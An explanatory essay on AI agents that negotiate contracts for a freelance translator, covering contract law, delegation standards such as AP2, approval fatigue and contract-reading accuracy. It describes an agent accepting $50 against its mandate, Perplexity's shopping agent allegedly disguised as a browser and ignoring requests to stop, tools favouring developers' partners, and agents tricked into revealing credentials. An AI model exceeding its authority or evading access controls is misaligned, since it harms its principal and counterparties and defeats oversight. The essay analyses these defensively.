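Under article 4, nothing in the model law requires anyone to use an automated system. Article 9 leaves in place any other law that requires disclosure, such as a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Under article 10, using software is no excuse for breaking a rule, and the guide extends this to breaking a contract.

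This model law doesn't apply until a country enacts it. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September covers 11 model laws but has no column for this one, so it doesn't show whether any country has done so. The 2025 Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade, which countries also have to enact, deals with automated contracting too, according to the law journal CILJ. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* says that the law aims to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UN texts. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) reports that in July 2026 UNCITRAL told its staff to work with the European Law Institute and others on model contract terms for automated contracting. Model terms may reach the translator sooner than legislation, since she and her client could copy them into the retainer.

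According to the guide, people were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and on platforms with agreed rules. Its drafters expected AI to move into more complicated bargaining, but they had little experience with software that keeps revising one person's contract.

### Quoine v B2C2: what did the software know?

The best-known case on mistakes by trading programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using a program written mainly by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's founders. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its software, and the exchange lost its feed of outside prices. Most of the usual orders disappeared. The exchange's software then treated some customers who had borrowed to trade as unable to cover their debts, and it automatically bought ether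 for them at the best price on offer.

B2C2 made the best offer. Boonen had programmed a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether for times when his program had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times that. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms said completed orders were irreversible.

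Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In general, a contract can fail if one party was wrong about an important term and the other knew it. But both sides had traded through programs, and no human knew about the trades while they were happening. The majority therefore considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had thought that only someone making a mistake would pay 10 bitcoin, and had set the price to take advantage of that person.

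The majority found that the programmer had set the fallback price to protect B2C2, and hadn't expected the exchange to fail as it did. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the price as a term of the contract. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would never make them buy so far from the market price. The trades stood, and Quoine was liable for breaking its contract by reversing them.

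Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. In his view, B2C2 shouldn't keep the profit just because it had arranged for no human to be watching.

The majority's approach depends on the program being deterministic, and AI agents are not. B2C2's program did only what Boonen had told it to do, and the trial judge had stressed that it had no mind of its own, so it made sense to ask what Boonen knew. But nobody at the provider of the translator's agent chose $50, or even knows that her client exists. The translator herself wrote the agent's mandate but not its reply. A court that looked for the programmer's state of mind would find nothing relevant to her contract.

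Looking at the user's state of mind seems more promising. A court could ask what the translator knew and wanted when she switched the agent on and during the negotiation. This approach keeps the majority's idea that knowledge belongs to people, and fits the reference to "use" in UETA's comments. But it would work badly if she read few or none of the messages, because the agent could take advantage of a client's obvious typing error without her knowing, and she would remain innocent.

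The agent's records might fill this gap. Suppose the client means to offer $66 an hour but types $666. A language model will very probably detect the mistake, and might even write "this looks like a typing error" in its working notes before accepting. Boonen's program kept no such notes. If a human representative had written that note, agency law would usually treat his knowledge as the translator's. A court that regards software as a mere tool has no such established rule, but it could apply Mance's test and ask what a reasonable person would have thought on reading the client's message. The court would then not have to decide what a language model knows. The test is also close to article 8, under which it matters what a party should have realised, and it seems to suit AI agents better than the majority's test.

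### Errors under American law

Section 10 of UETA covers errors in two situations. In the first, the parties have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors, such as a confirmation email before any change of rate. If one side follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of any error the other side would have caught by following it.

The second protects a human who makes an error while dealing with the other side's software. If the client types $666 into a chat with the translator's agent, and the agent gives no chance to correct it, the client can undo the error. To do so, the client must tell the translator promptly, follow any reasonable instructions for returning what was received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't remove this protection by contract. An agent that repeats the terms and asks the human to confirm them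 before accepting therefore makes its principal's deal harder to undo.

Section 10 is much less useful to the translator when her own agent makes the error, because the second rule covers only errors that an individual makes with someone else's electronic agent. Unless she and the client have agreed on a security procedure, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. An American court would generally ask whether the mistake concerned something basic to the deal and made a serious difference to it, and whether she had taken the risk of it. She would also have to show that the client had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. The client could argue that anyone who lets a language model answer her email accepts the risk of wrong answers.

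In a similar example from Proskauer, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the AI tool buys a pair for £250. The user may be bound by the contract with the shop and then try to recover the money from the developer, whose terms of service will probably disclaim responsibility.

### Tool, legal agent or legal person?

Treating software as a tool makes the rule simple. The client can't see the translator's mandate and shouldn't have to investigate before accepting a plain yes. The translator chose the agent, set its limits and gains from its work, so she is better placed than the client to prevent errors. The rule also stops businesses from avoiding liability by blaming their software. In a 2024 case before a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot, which had given a grieving customer wrong information about fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.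 The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

But the user may not control the tool. Proskauer notes that a developer could design an AI tool to favour the developer's commercial partners over better deals for the user. UETA's comments find the user's intention in "the programming and use of the machine" as if the two were the same, but here the provider programs the tool and the translator uses it. Proskauer also questions the comments' claim that a tool "has no independent volition of its own", which may fit future AI less well than it fit the software of 1999.

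A second group of writers would apply agency law by analogy. Samir Chopra and Laurence White made a detailed case for this in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). If courts treated the translator's agent like a human representative, a client who knew she had instructed it to accept no less than $60 couldn't hold her to $50, but one who didn't know could rely on apparent authority. Agency law also already has rules on ratification and on whose knowledge counts, a question the Singapore judges struggled with.

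The analogy with a human representative fails in other ways too. Software can't consent to act for anyone in the way the Restatement requires. It also has no money, so it can't compensate a client when it oversteps, as a human representative may have to. A client who loses the deal would have nobody to claim from except perhaps the provider. Apparent authority also depends partly on custom. Most people in business have some idea of what a sales manager can normally agree to, but no such custom exists yet for AI agents. A client who gets an email from one can't easily tell whether it may change the rate or only arrange a call.

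The third position gives AI agents some legal status of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The best argument for this is that the law already lets companies, which aren't human either, own property, make contracts and be sued, because this is useful. An AI agent with its own funds or insurance could compensate the client when it exceeds its mandate, which would fix the main weakness of the agency analogy. Legal status for the agent would also remove the need to pretend that the translator intended something nobody intended.

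Whoever funded an agent to meet claims against it would want to contribute as little as possible. A provider could give each agent $100 and direct every complaint to it. Unless the law required enough funds or insurance, giving agents legal status would protect providers and users at the client's expense. A law that required insurance could place the duty directly on the provider without creating a new kind of person. The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

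For a contract like the retainer, the choice between the first two positions matters less than it seems. Article 8 starts from the tool view but, like apparent authority, makes the outcome depend on what the client knew. Patel expects judges to keep asking their usual questions about notice, authority and reasonableness rather than create a special law for AI. That seems most likely, and it means the translator can protect herself by telling the client about her agent's limits. An AI agent's legal status would matter more if it ran a business with no identifiable person behind it, which isn't her situation.

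### Does the client have to deal with an AI agent?

In general, people can choose whom they negotiate with and how. The client can ignore the agent's emails, ask to speak to the translator, or refuse to discuss the rate. Neither Article 4 of the model law nor UETA's requirement that both sides agree to deal electronically limits this freedom. If the translator's agent keeps writing, the client can still end the retainer with 60 days' notice.

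A harder question is whether a company can keep an agent out of a system that the agent's principal is entitled to use. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had broken laws against unauthorised computer access by disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the customer and should have the customer's permissions.

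In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Amazon was likely to show that the agent needed permission from both the customer and Amazon, but had only the customer's. An appeals court paused the order later that month, but neither ruling is a final decision on who is right.

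If Chesney's reasoning holds, the client in the portal example could let the translator log in but bar her agent, and the provider could be liable if the agent logged in anyway. This would give large companies considerable power over which agents their suppliers and customers can use. It wouldn't affect an agent that only sends emails, since anyone can write to the client's address. The case also doesn't settle whether an order placed by an unwelcome agent is binding. Amazon could object to how the agent got in and still have a valid sale to the customer.

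### The $50 acceptance

Suppose the translator's mandate bars her agent from going below $60 an hour. With six months of the retainer left, the client emails her at an address the agent manages and proposes $50. The agent misjudges how much she wants to keep the client and replies, "Agreed, $50 from next month." At 20 hours a month, this would cost her $1,200.

The reply matches the offer, and under UETA, E-SIGN and the model law it is no defence that software wrote it. The reply very likely counts as her act, because she set the agent up to handle the retainer. Under article 7, it doesn't matter that she didn't expect the result.

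Her best chance is to show that the client should have known the acceptance was an error. If she had told the client in writing that her agent couldn't go below $60, she would have a good argument under article 8 in countries that have enacted it, under American law on mistake, and by analogy with apparent authority. An earlier message from the agent giving $60 as her minimum would also help. But negotiators often go below a stated minimum, so the client might reasonably have thought she had changed her mind.

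If the minimum appeared only in her private mandate, she is probably bound. A 17% cut is quite ordinary, and nothing in the email would have warned the client. *Quoine* supports this. The majority let trades at 250 times the market price stand because the programmer hadn't known of or exploited a mistake, and a client who makes a normal offer and has it accepted seems at least as innocent.

She should write to the client as soon as she finds out, saying that the agent had no permission to accept the change and that she doesn't agree to it. The client may well agree to drop it, especially if nobody has relied on the new rate yet. If she says nothing and sends the next invoice at $50, a court could treat that as ratification, and she would lose the arguments she had against the change. An agent that prepares her invoices automatically might send that invoice before she has read the email.

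The client might still have to meet other legal requirements for changing an existing contract, and the agent's user might have a claim against the provider. Neither protects the user as reliably as telling the client in advance what the agent can't agree to.

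## Giving an agent limited authority that others can check

The translator can tell the client in advance what her agent can't agree to, but this protects her only if the client can trust the message, since anyone can send an email claiming to be her agent. Before relying on the agent's "yes", the client needs to know who the translator is, that the agent acts for her, which terms it may agree to, and that she hasn't withdrawn its authority.

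South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to check most of this. A third party could verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the action. They argue that limits written into the agent's instructions aren't enough, because the model may not follow them and the other side never sees them. In one of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials. The portal gives the agent a doctor's full access and opens every record, including a video that the agent can't process. The doctor may then trust a diagnosis that ignored the video. Similarly, if the translator's agent writes from her usual mailbox, her client could mistake the agent's guess for the translator's own decision.

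### A mandate for the translator

Her mandate could be short:

> My AI agent may agree to changes in this retainer for me if, after the change:
>
> - the rate is at least $60 an hour;
> - the client pays within 45 days;
> - the work is between 15 and 25 hours a month;
> - the liability, ownership and notice clauses are the same as now.
>
> The agent must ask me about any other change before it answers. If I don't reply, the answer is no. This mandate ends on 31 January 2027, or earlier if I withdraw it.

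If the client offers $66 an hour paid in 15 days and changes nothing else, the agent can accept without asking her. An offer of $69 paid in 60 days has to go back to her because it exceeds her 45-day payment limit. She may well prefer that offer if she doesn't mind waiting for the money. So the limit marks where she wants to decide for herself, not necessarily where she would refuse.

### One delegation from start to finish

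The provider first checks that the person setting up the agent is the translator. South and colleagues suggest linking the mandate to an email account or to a stronger digital identity. The email account is probably enough for a client who has exchanged emails with her for six months, but strangers might want more. According to *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026), the industry group FIDO Alliance and a project called WE BUILD see the European Union's digital identity wallets as part of the foundation for trusting AI agents.

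She then signs the mandate with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular document and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone later changes $60 to $50, the check fails. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Its *Agent Authorization* describes how the agent drafts the mandate but the user reads and approves it on a "trusted surface". This screen must run on ordinary code with no language model involved, so the agent can't show her one mandate and have her sign another.

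Next, the agent receives a credential that works for perhaps an hour. Many designs build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. A calendar app that reads someone's appointments typically works this way. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, warns that OAuth doesn't suit agents without changes. Either the agent reuses the person's own access token, so nobody can tell its actions from the person's, or it gets a permanent key that grants far too much access. The survey also describes keeping the real credentials in a separate vault and giving the agent only a reference to them, so that someone who tricked the agent into revealing everything it had stored would get no password.

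When the agent accepts an offer, it sends the client the proposed amendment with the credential attached. The client's software checks the translator's signature, the agent's key and the expiry date, and checks that the new terms are within the limits. AP2 requires ordinary code to do such checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation, so a persuasive message can't change the result. The translator's agent should check the client's agent in the same way. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent, where an impostor could submit false claims if neither verified the other.

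Both sides keep a record. Under AP2, the seller must return a receipt whether it accepts or rejects the mandate, and the receipt contains a fingerprint of that exact mandate. In a dispute, the parties can use the mandate and receipt to show what each of them saw.

Finally, the translator can withdraw the mandate. Loyal Agents' model agreement gives the provider 60 seconds to cut off access after she does. But a signed mandate looks just as genuine after she withdraws it, so the client has to check an up-to-date list of withdrawn mandates or accept only recent credentials. If credentials last an hour and the client doesn't check the list, a stolen one could work for up to an hour after she thinks she has stopped it. She should also email the client herself, since a client who hasn't heard of the withdrawal may still be able to hold her to a deal.

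For a single retainer, she could do without much of this machinery and write to the client: "Until 31 January, my agent can agree changes to rate, payment and hours. Anything else needs an email from me." The cryptography becomes worth the trouble when the other party is a stranger or software that handles thousands of agents.

### Limits that the other side can read

A client who can read the whole mandate knows that the agent may accept payment after 45 days, so they have little reason to offer 30. The minimum rate reveals less, because the client already pays $60, but it still shows that the agent doesn't have to get a raise.

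AP2 partly avoids this problem by splitting the authority in two. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a Checkout Mandate, which goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which can contain the budget and goes to the companies handling the payment. The shop needn't learn the budget unless it processes its own payments. A similar split could work for the retainer. An independent service would read the limits and tell the client only whether a proposed amendment is within them. The client could still find the limit by asking about 40 days, then 45, then 50. To prevent that, the service should check only complete amendments that the client has already signed.

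A zero-knowledge proof might remove the need to trust such a service. This kind of proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenwood and Stern, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, recommend it for protecting personal data when agents make purchases. In principle, it could also prove that $66 is above a secret minimum.

### Existing designs, and what they cover

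AP2 is the most detailed of these designs, but it covers only payments. The user can approve a finished purchase directly or sign an "open" mandate that lets the agent buy under set conditions, such as buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. When the agent finds a match, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates. The built-in limits on a checkout are lists of acceptable shops and items, so they don't cover contract terms such as hours or notice periods.

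Developers can add new limits to AP2, but *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires each one to have a unique name, a data format and an exact method for checking it. "At least $60 an hour" would be easy to define, but "No change to liability" is harder. Code can check that the wording of the liability clause hasn't changed, but a new sentence under "Delivery" could still make the translator pay for a client's missed deadline.

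AP2 is also designed for short tasks. It recommends the earliest expiry that still lets the agent finish, and a sample mandate for buying sneakers lasts one hour. But the translator needs her agent to watch the retainer for months. One solution would be to keep the long-lived mandate with the provider and issue a short-lived credential only when there is an offer to accept.

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which is developing it into a shared standard. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, which is also reviewing a Mastercard design for recording what a user approved. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working more generally on how people delegate actions to agents. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment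 cards, has published its own draft for card payments by agents.

The broader identity designs could carry contract terms, but someone would first have to define those terms in a form that software can check. South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for proving who someone is. They want to turn permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules, and they mention negotiation between agents as a possible use. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), which cites several draft standards for agents, including one for agents acting on behalf of users. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), a single author's specification despite its official-sounding name, proposes another extension, which would record how authority passes from one agent to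 the next.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority, how to withdraw its keys, and how to give it only the access it needs when nobody can predict what it will do. They planned to start with companies' own agents and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The translator's agent looks like one of these to her client. NIST has since received about 650 responses and decided to include consumer uses as well, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. It has also warned about people sharing too many of their credentials with their agents.

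Loyal Agents' agreement isn't limited to payments either. It puts the user's limits in a separate file that binds the provider, and requires the agent to decline anything beyond them. But the agreement is between the user and the provider, so the client can't check it.

The signed document that Anthropic has reportedly considered would be closer to the translator's mandate. The report relies on one unnamed person close to the company, and Anthropic hasn't published a design. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, compares the document to a power of attorney. Clubic compares it to the mandate in article 1984 of the French Civil Code, which gives one person the power to do something in another's name. The French comparison is imperfect because the rule requires a person on both sides. A signature shows only that the user approved the wording. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers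 have suggested testing whether an agent has understood its client, which would catch misunderstandings that a signature doesn't reveal.

### When the agent should ask

If the translator's agent asked for her approval before every email, she would probably stop reading the requests. Greenwood and Stern raised this concern in 2025, noting that many people barely skim terms of service before they click "I Agree". Biometric Update reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity work, calls the danger "consent exhaustion".

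The best figures on how people respond to an agent's permission requests come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

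Anthropic was promoting that automated check, and the comparison doesn't count harmless commands that the check would have blocked by mistake. The testers were also in a test environment, with none of their own work at risk. The translator would probably be more careful, because she would be deciding about her own income, and a few times a month at most. Still, she seems unlikely to catch nearly everything, given that 83% of testers missed an obvious danger early on.

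Some users deal with constant permission requests by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An agent that asks too often can therefore end up with less supervision than one that asks occasionally.

Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* reports that the agents in Anthropic's Project Deal, by contrast, asked for no approval once the week-long market had opened in December 2025. The 69 employees had $100 each to spend, and their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, an average of about $22 per deal. Participants said they would pay for something similar. But those with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice, so user satisfaction isn't good evidence that an agent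 can do without supervision. A bad rate in a retainer also does harm for longer than a bad deal on a used bicycle, because it applies until the retainer ends.

How the agent asks may matter as much as how often. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from taste, since a plan contains more to dislike than a routine command. But it still suggests that the translator's agent should negotiate first, then bring her one complete proposal. For the $69 offer, it could write: "You would earn $180 more a month but wait 30 days longer for each payment. Accept, refuse, or ask for 45 days?" She can answer in a minute, and there is no "approve" button to click out of habit.

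The model alone shouldn't decide when to ask the translator. In Pochampally's tests, described earlier, models asked less often once they were carrying out a task. Ordinary code can compare an offer with the mandate and hold back the reply until the translator answers. The client should also be able to insist on hearing from her. AP2 lets a shop do this by returning an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase herself.

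### What the limits miss

Suppose the client proposes 15 hours a month at $60, paid after 45 days. Each term is within the mandate, so the agent could accept. The translator would then earn $900 a month instead of $1,200 and wait two weeks longer for it. In return she would get only five free hours a month, which she may not be able to fill.

She could add a rule for the whole package, such as requiring the agent to ask if her monthly pay would fall below $1,200. The agent could also use the value model from her preferences and ask whenever an offer is worth less to her than the current contract. If each day of waiting for payment lowers the value of her hourly rate by 10 cents, $60 an hour paid after 45 days is worth only $58.50 on today's payment terms, so the agent would have to ask about that too. But a package rule covers only the terms somebody has put a number on, and it applies to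 one contract at a time. If she has four retainers like this one, four separate agreements to go from 20 to 25 hours would take her from 80 hours a month to 100, and each would be within its own mandate.

Authority can also spread when an agent passes work to other agents. The translator's agent might use one sub-agent to look up what other translators charge and another to read her invoices. If it gives them its own credential because that is easiest, the invoice reader can also accept a new rate. Each sub-agent should get only the authority it needs, such as permission to read invoices until 5 p.m. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the person who gave it.

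Without that link, withdrawing the mandate may not stop every sub-agent. The translator could shut down her main agent, and a sub-agent it started last week could still have access to her mailbox. Until the standards improve, she would do better to choose a provider that doesn't let sub-agents accept terms and that cancels their credentials together with the main agent's.

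## Watching a contract and deciding when to reopen it

The mandate sets out what the translator's agent may agree to, but not when it should ask the client for a change. To decide that, the agent needs to know what the retainer says, compare it with what is happening, and judge whether a difference is worth raising. Several recent systems use a language model to read the contract once and store the terms in a form that ordinary code can check, rather than having the model reread the whole contract each time the translator sends an invoice.

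### Turning a clause into a record

Suppose the retainer says: "The Client will pay each invoice within 30 days of receiving it, except as stated in clause 9." The agent could store this as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who must act | Client |
| Duty | Pay the invoice |
| Amount | Hours worked × $60 (from clause 3) |
| Deadline | 30 days |
| Counted from | Client receives the invoice |
| Exception | Clause 9 |
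| In force | From signing until an amendment replaces it |
| Where to check | Sent invoices, bank account |
| Source | The clause, word for word |

*An end-to-end agentic pipeline for smart contract translation and quality evaluation* (2026) uses similar headings, including parties, financial terms, dates, obligations and conditions. Keeping the original wording lets the translator check an entry without searching the contract. Banks and traders share a format for derivatives contracts, the Common Domain Model, but *AI4Contracts* (2025) reports that converting complex agreements into it is still difficult. Her agent would probably have to use its provider's own format.

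The "counted from" field is easy to get wrong. If she sends an invoice on 1 March and the client receives it through its portal on 6 March, payment is due on 5 April. An agent that counts from the invoice date would treat a payment on 3 April as late. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) used a language model to extract linked dates from 41 contracts. The model found ten links that code could use to calculate a date, but only three passed a check against the text. It nearly always got the length of time right but tended to attach it to the wrong event, in one case counting 21 days from the date of a letter instead of from the agreement's entry into force.

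Missed cross-references cause a different error. Suppose clause 9 lets the client withhold payment for a translation the client reasonably considers defective. If the agent's record of the payment terms omits clause 9, the agent will accuse the client of breach when the client is entitled to withhold payment. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) has a model list every other clause that a given clause refers to, explicitly or by implication. That should catch an explicit mention of "clause 9", but a definition of "invoice" on the last page is easier to miss.

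Some terms have no exact equivalent in code. The retainer might require the translator to make "reasonable efforts" to return urgent documents quickly. As *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) explains, software that monitors events can never show a breach of a duty with no deadline, because the person might still perform it later. A language model will usually give an answer anyway. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that confidently classified installing a trampoline as landscaping, but gave the opposite answer when the prompt changed. The agent should therefore store "reasonable efforts" as written, rather than invent a term such as "within eight hours", and refer any question about it to the translator.

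Even plain sentences rely on unstated assumptions. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled examples from real confidentiality agreements according to strict logic. Of the 109 labels they changed, 89 became "neutral", meaning that the text alone doesn't settle the question. One agreement covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would take that to include speech, but a logic program needs that assumption stated explicitly. Two trained annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples, and language models often treated unsettled questions as settled.

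Writing the rules as code can also hide mistakes. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model translated English rules into code, and three of the four translations that passed had errors in meaning that triggered no warning.

### How accurately models read contracts

Much of the testing still uses two datasets from 2021. CUAD contains 510 commercial contracts in which trained law students marked 41 kinds of clause. ContractNLI, which Wang and colleagues relabelled, tests whether a model can tell if a confidentiality agreement supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) found that none of the open models it tested on ContractNLI matched the overall accuracy of an older, much smaller model trained for the task.

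*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,128 questions about 102 CUAD contracts, such as when a contract starts or whether it grants a licence. The best F1 score, which combines the share of a model's extracted text that was right with the share of the right text it found, was 0.644 out of 1. An answer counted as correct only if it included the whole passage the annotators had marked, so some of the failures were probably useful answers that stopped a sentence early.

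*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on all 510 contracts in CUAD. The models reported finding 8% to 19% of the clause types that were absent and missed 4.5% to 18% of those that were present. Both rates were about 12% for GPT-5.2. Since roughly two-thirds of the clause types are absent from a typical CUAD contract, GPT-5.2 would invent about three clauses and miss one or two per contract.

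The models did worse at stating what the clauses said. Among the clauses they had correctly found, they misstated 65% to 74% of those about amounts or duties and 29% to 35% of those about dates. These figures may well overstate how often a user would be misled, because leaving out one exception made the whole answer wrong, and another language model did the marking without human checks. But a missing exception is the kind of error that would make the translator's agent wrongly accuse a client. Qwen3-32B more often dropped conditions, while GPT-5.2 more often added them.

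A smaller test is closer to what her agent needs. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had models fill in 26 fields for 24 contracts, giving a short answer and the exact words that supported it. Lawyers had labelled 508 answers. Five leading general models scored between 0.78 and 0.82 overall. They scored at least 0.97 on naming the parties, but 0.61 to 0.77 on the notice period for ending the contract and 0.48 to 0.90 on payment terms. None exceeded 0.48 on annual contract value, partly because the scoring didn't allow for different ways of writing the same sum. Contracts also often leave the reader to work out the total, and the translator's retainer may not state the $14,400 figure anywhere.

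The legal software company Onit ran that test, and its own model scored highest, at 0.84. The contracts were also much longer than a freelancer's retainer, so a model might do better on hers. The general models cost between 15 and 46 cents per contract, so she could afford to have two of them read her retainer and see where their answers differ.

Finding a contract term is easier than applying it. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) tested models on 400 simulated events, such as shipments to be billed, under four real agreements. Models that reread the contract each time were right in 58% to 83% of cases, while a system that first turned the clauses into code was right in 99.5%. The models rarely got the arithmetic wrong, but in 71% of their errors they used the wrong input or condition, such as the price for a different weight. The test comes from a company that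 uses the code-based system, and it covers only clauses that can be calculated, which excludes terms like "reasonable efforts".

Zhyrko and colleagues found a similar advantage for calculating in code. They tested their system on 427 variations of real employment cases. Where both methods gave an answer, it got the deadline right 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a model answering directly. But it declined to answer a third of the cases, and if those count as errors, it did slightly worse than the model. The translator is still better off with an agent that tells her it can't work out when a payment is due than with one that guesses, as long as it doesn't ask her every week.

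Language models are good at guessing contract terms they can't see. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked models and experienced lawyers to predict it from the rest. The models were right 88% of the time and the lawyers 59%. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%. The translator's agent could use this skill to suggest what she and the client would probably have agreed about Sunday work. The same skill is a liability when the agent is supposed to report what the contract says. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that models' expectations about common amounts sometimes override the text. The translator's unusual terms are likely to be the ones she bargained for, so she should check the amounts, deadlines and exceptions in the record herself before the agent starts using it.

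### What should trigger a review

Each entry in the record needs a source of current information. Her invoices show how many hours she worked, and her bank account shows when the client paid. Offers from other clients are good evidence of what her work is worth, because those clients are prepared to pay what they offer. Published rates cover more translators but may be old or refer to other languages. The agent needs only a calendar to track the renewal date.

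The agent also needs a threshold for each change. One payment three days late doesn't justify reopening a contract, but three late payments in a row might. The parties can write some thresholds into the retainer, for example by agreeing to review the hours if she works more than 25 in two consecutive months. Olga Mack, who runs a contract-data company, writes in Above the Law that some commercial agreements in 2025 began to replace fixed-date notices with ones triggered by events. She describes these as early, unstandardised experiments. If the rate already adjusts by a formula, the agent only has to check that the client applied it.

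New law is the hardest source to monitor. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 413 questions about US law, with tools for searching cases and the web. The best agent answered 42.9% fully correctly, meaning that every point was right and every source checked out. If the translator's agent thinks a new law entitles her to faster payment, it should send her the law so she can look into it before anyone mentions it to the client.

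### When it is worth asking

Once the agent has found a change, it should reopen the contract if

p × g × h > c

where p is the chance that the client agrees, g is the gain per hour, h is the number of hours left under the contract, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose another client offers the translator $64 an hour. Her agent estimates that she has a 50% chance of raising her current rate from $60 to $67, a target that depends on how the two sides bargain. With eight months (160 hours) left, the expected gain is 0.5 × $7 × 160 = $560. If asking costs $100 in time and goodwill, the agent should ask. With one month (20 hours) left, the expected gain is only $70, so it should wait. She can still ask for the raise when the retainer comes up for renewal, when the new rate would apply to 240 hours and the expected gain would be $840.

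The agent's estimate of 50% may be little more than a guess, but with 160 hours left that hardly matters, because asking is worthwhile if the chance is above about 9%. With 40 hours left, the chance would have to be above 36%, so a poor estimate could easily lead to the wrong decision.

The cost of asking is harder to estimate. Of the $100, $60 is for an hour of her time and $40 is for goodwill. If the client ended the retainer and she needed two months to fill the hours, she would lose $2,400, so the $40 is equivalent to a 1-in-60 chance of that loss. If the chance were 1 in 4, asking would cost $660 and she should not ask. She would lose much less if she could take the work the other client has offered instead.

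An agent that applies the rule each month should learn from the client's answers, or it will become a nuisance. Suppose the client refuses in the first month. With 140 hours left, an agent that still assumed a 50% chance of success would expect to gain $490 and would ask again. If the refusal lowers its estimate to 10%, the expected gain is $98 and the agent should wait for something to change.

Repeated requests to renegotiate also use up the client's goodwill. If the first request has a 2% chance of making the client leave, and each further request doubles that chance, four requests carry a 27% chance of losing the client. These percentages are invented, and the translator would have only her experience with this client to estimate the real ones. The client may also dislike being asked by software more than being asked by her, particularly if it suspects the software can keep asking indefinitely.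 A simple limit in code, such as one request every six months unless she approves another, would protect her from an agent that underestimates this risk.

### False alarms, missed changes and bad data

By the same figures, raising a false alarm with the client costs the translator $100. Overlooking the chance of a better rate costs her $70 a month in expected earnings, so she can usually wait a week while the agent checks that the $64 offer is real and covers similar work. Missing the renewal date could cost much more, because the old rate might then apply for another year. The agent should therefore warn her early about dates, even if some warnings prove unnecessary, since each takes her a minute to read and the client never hears of it.

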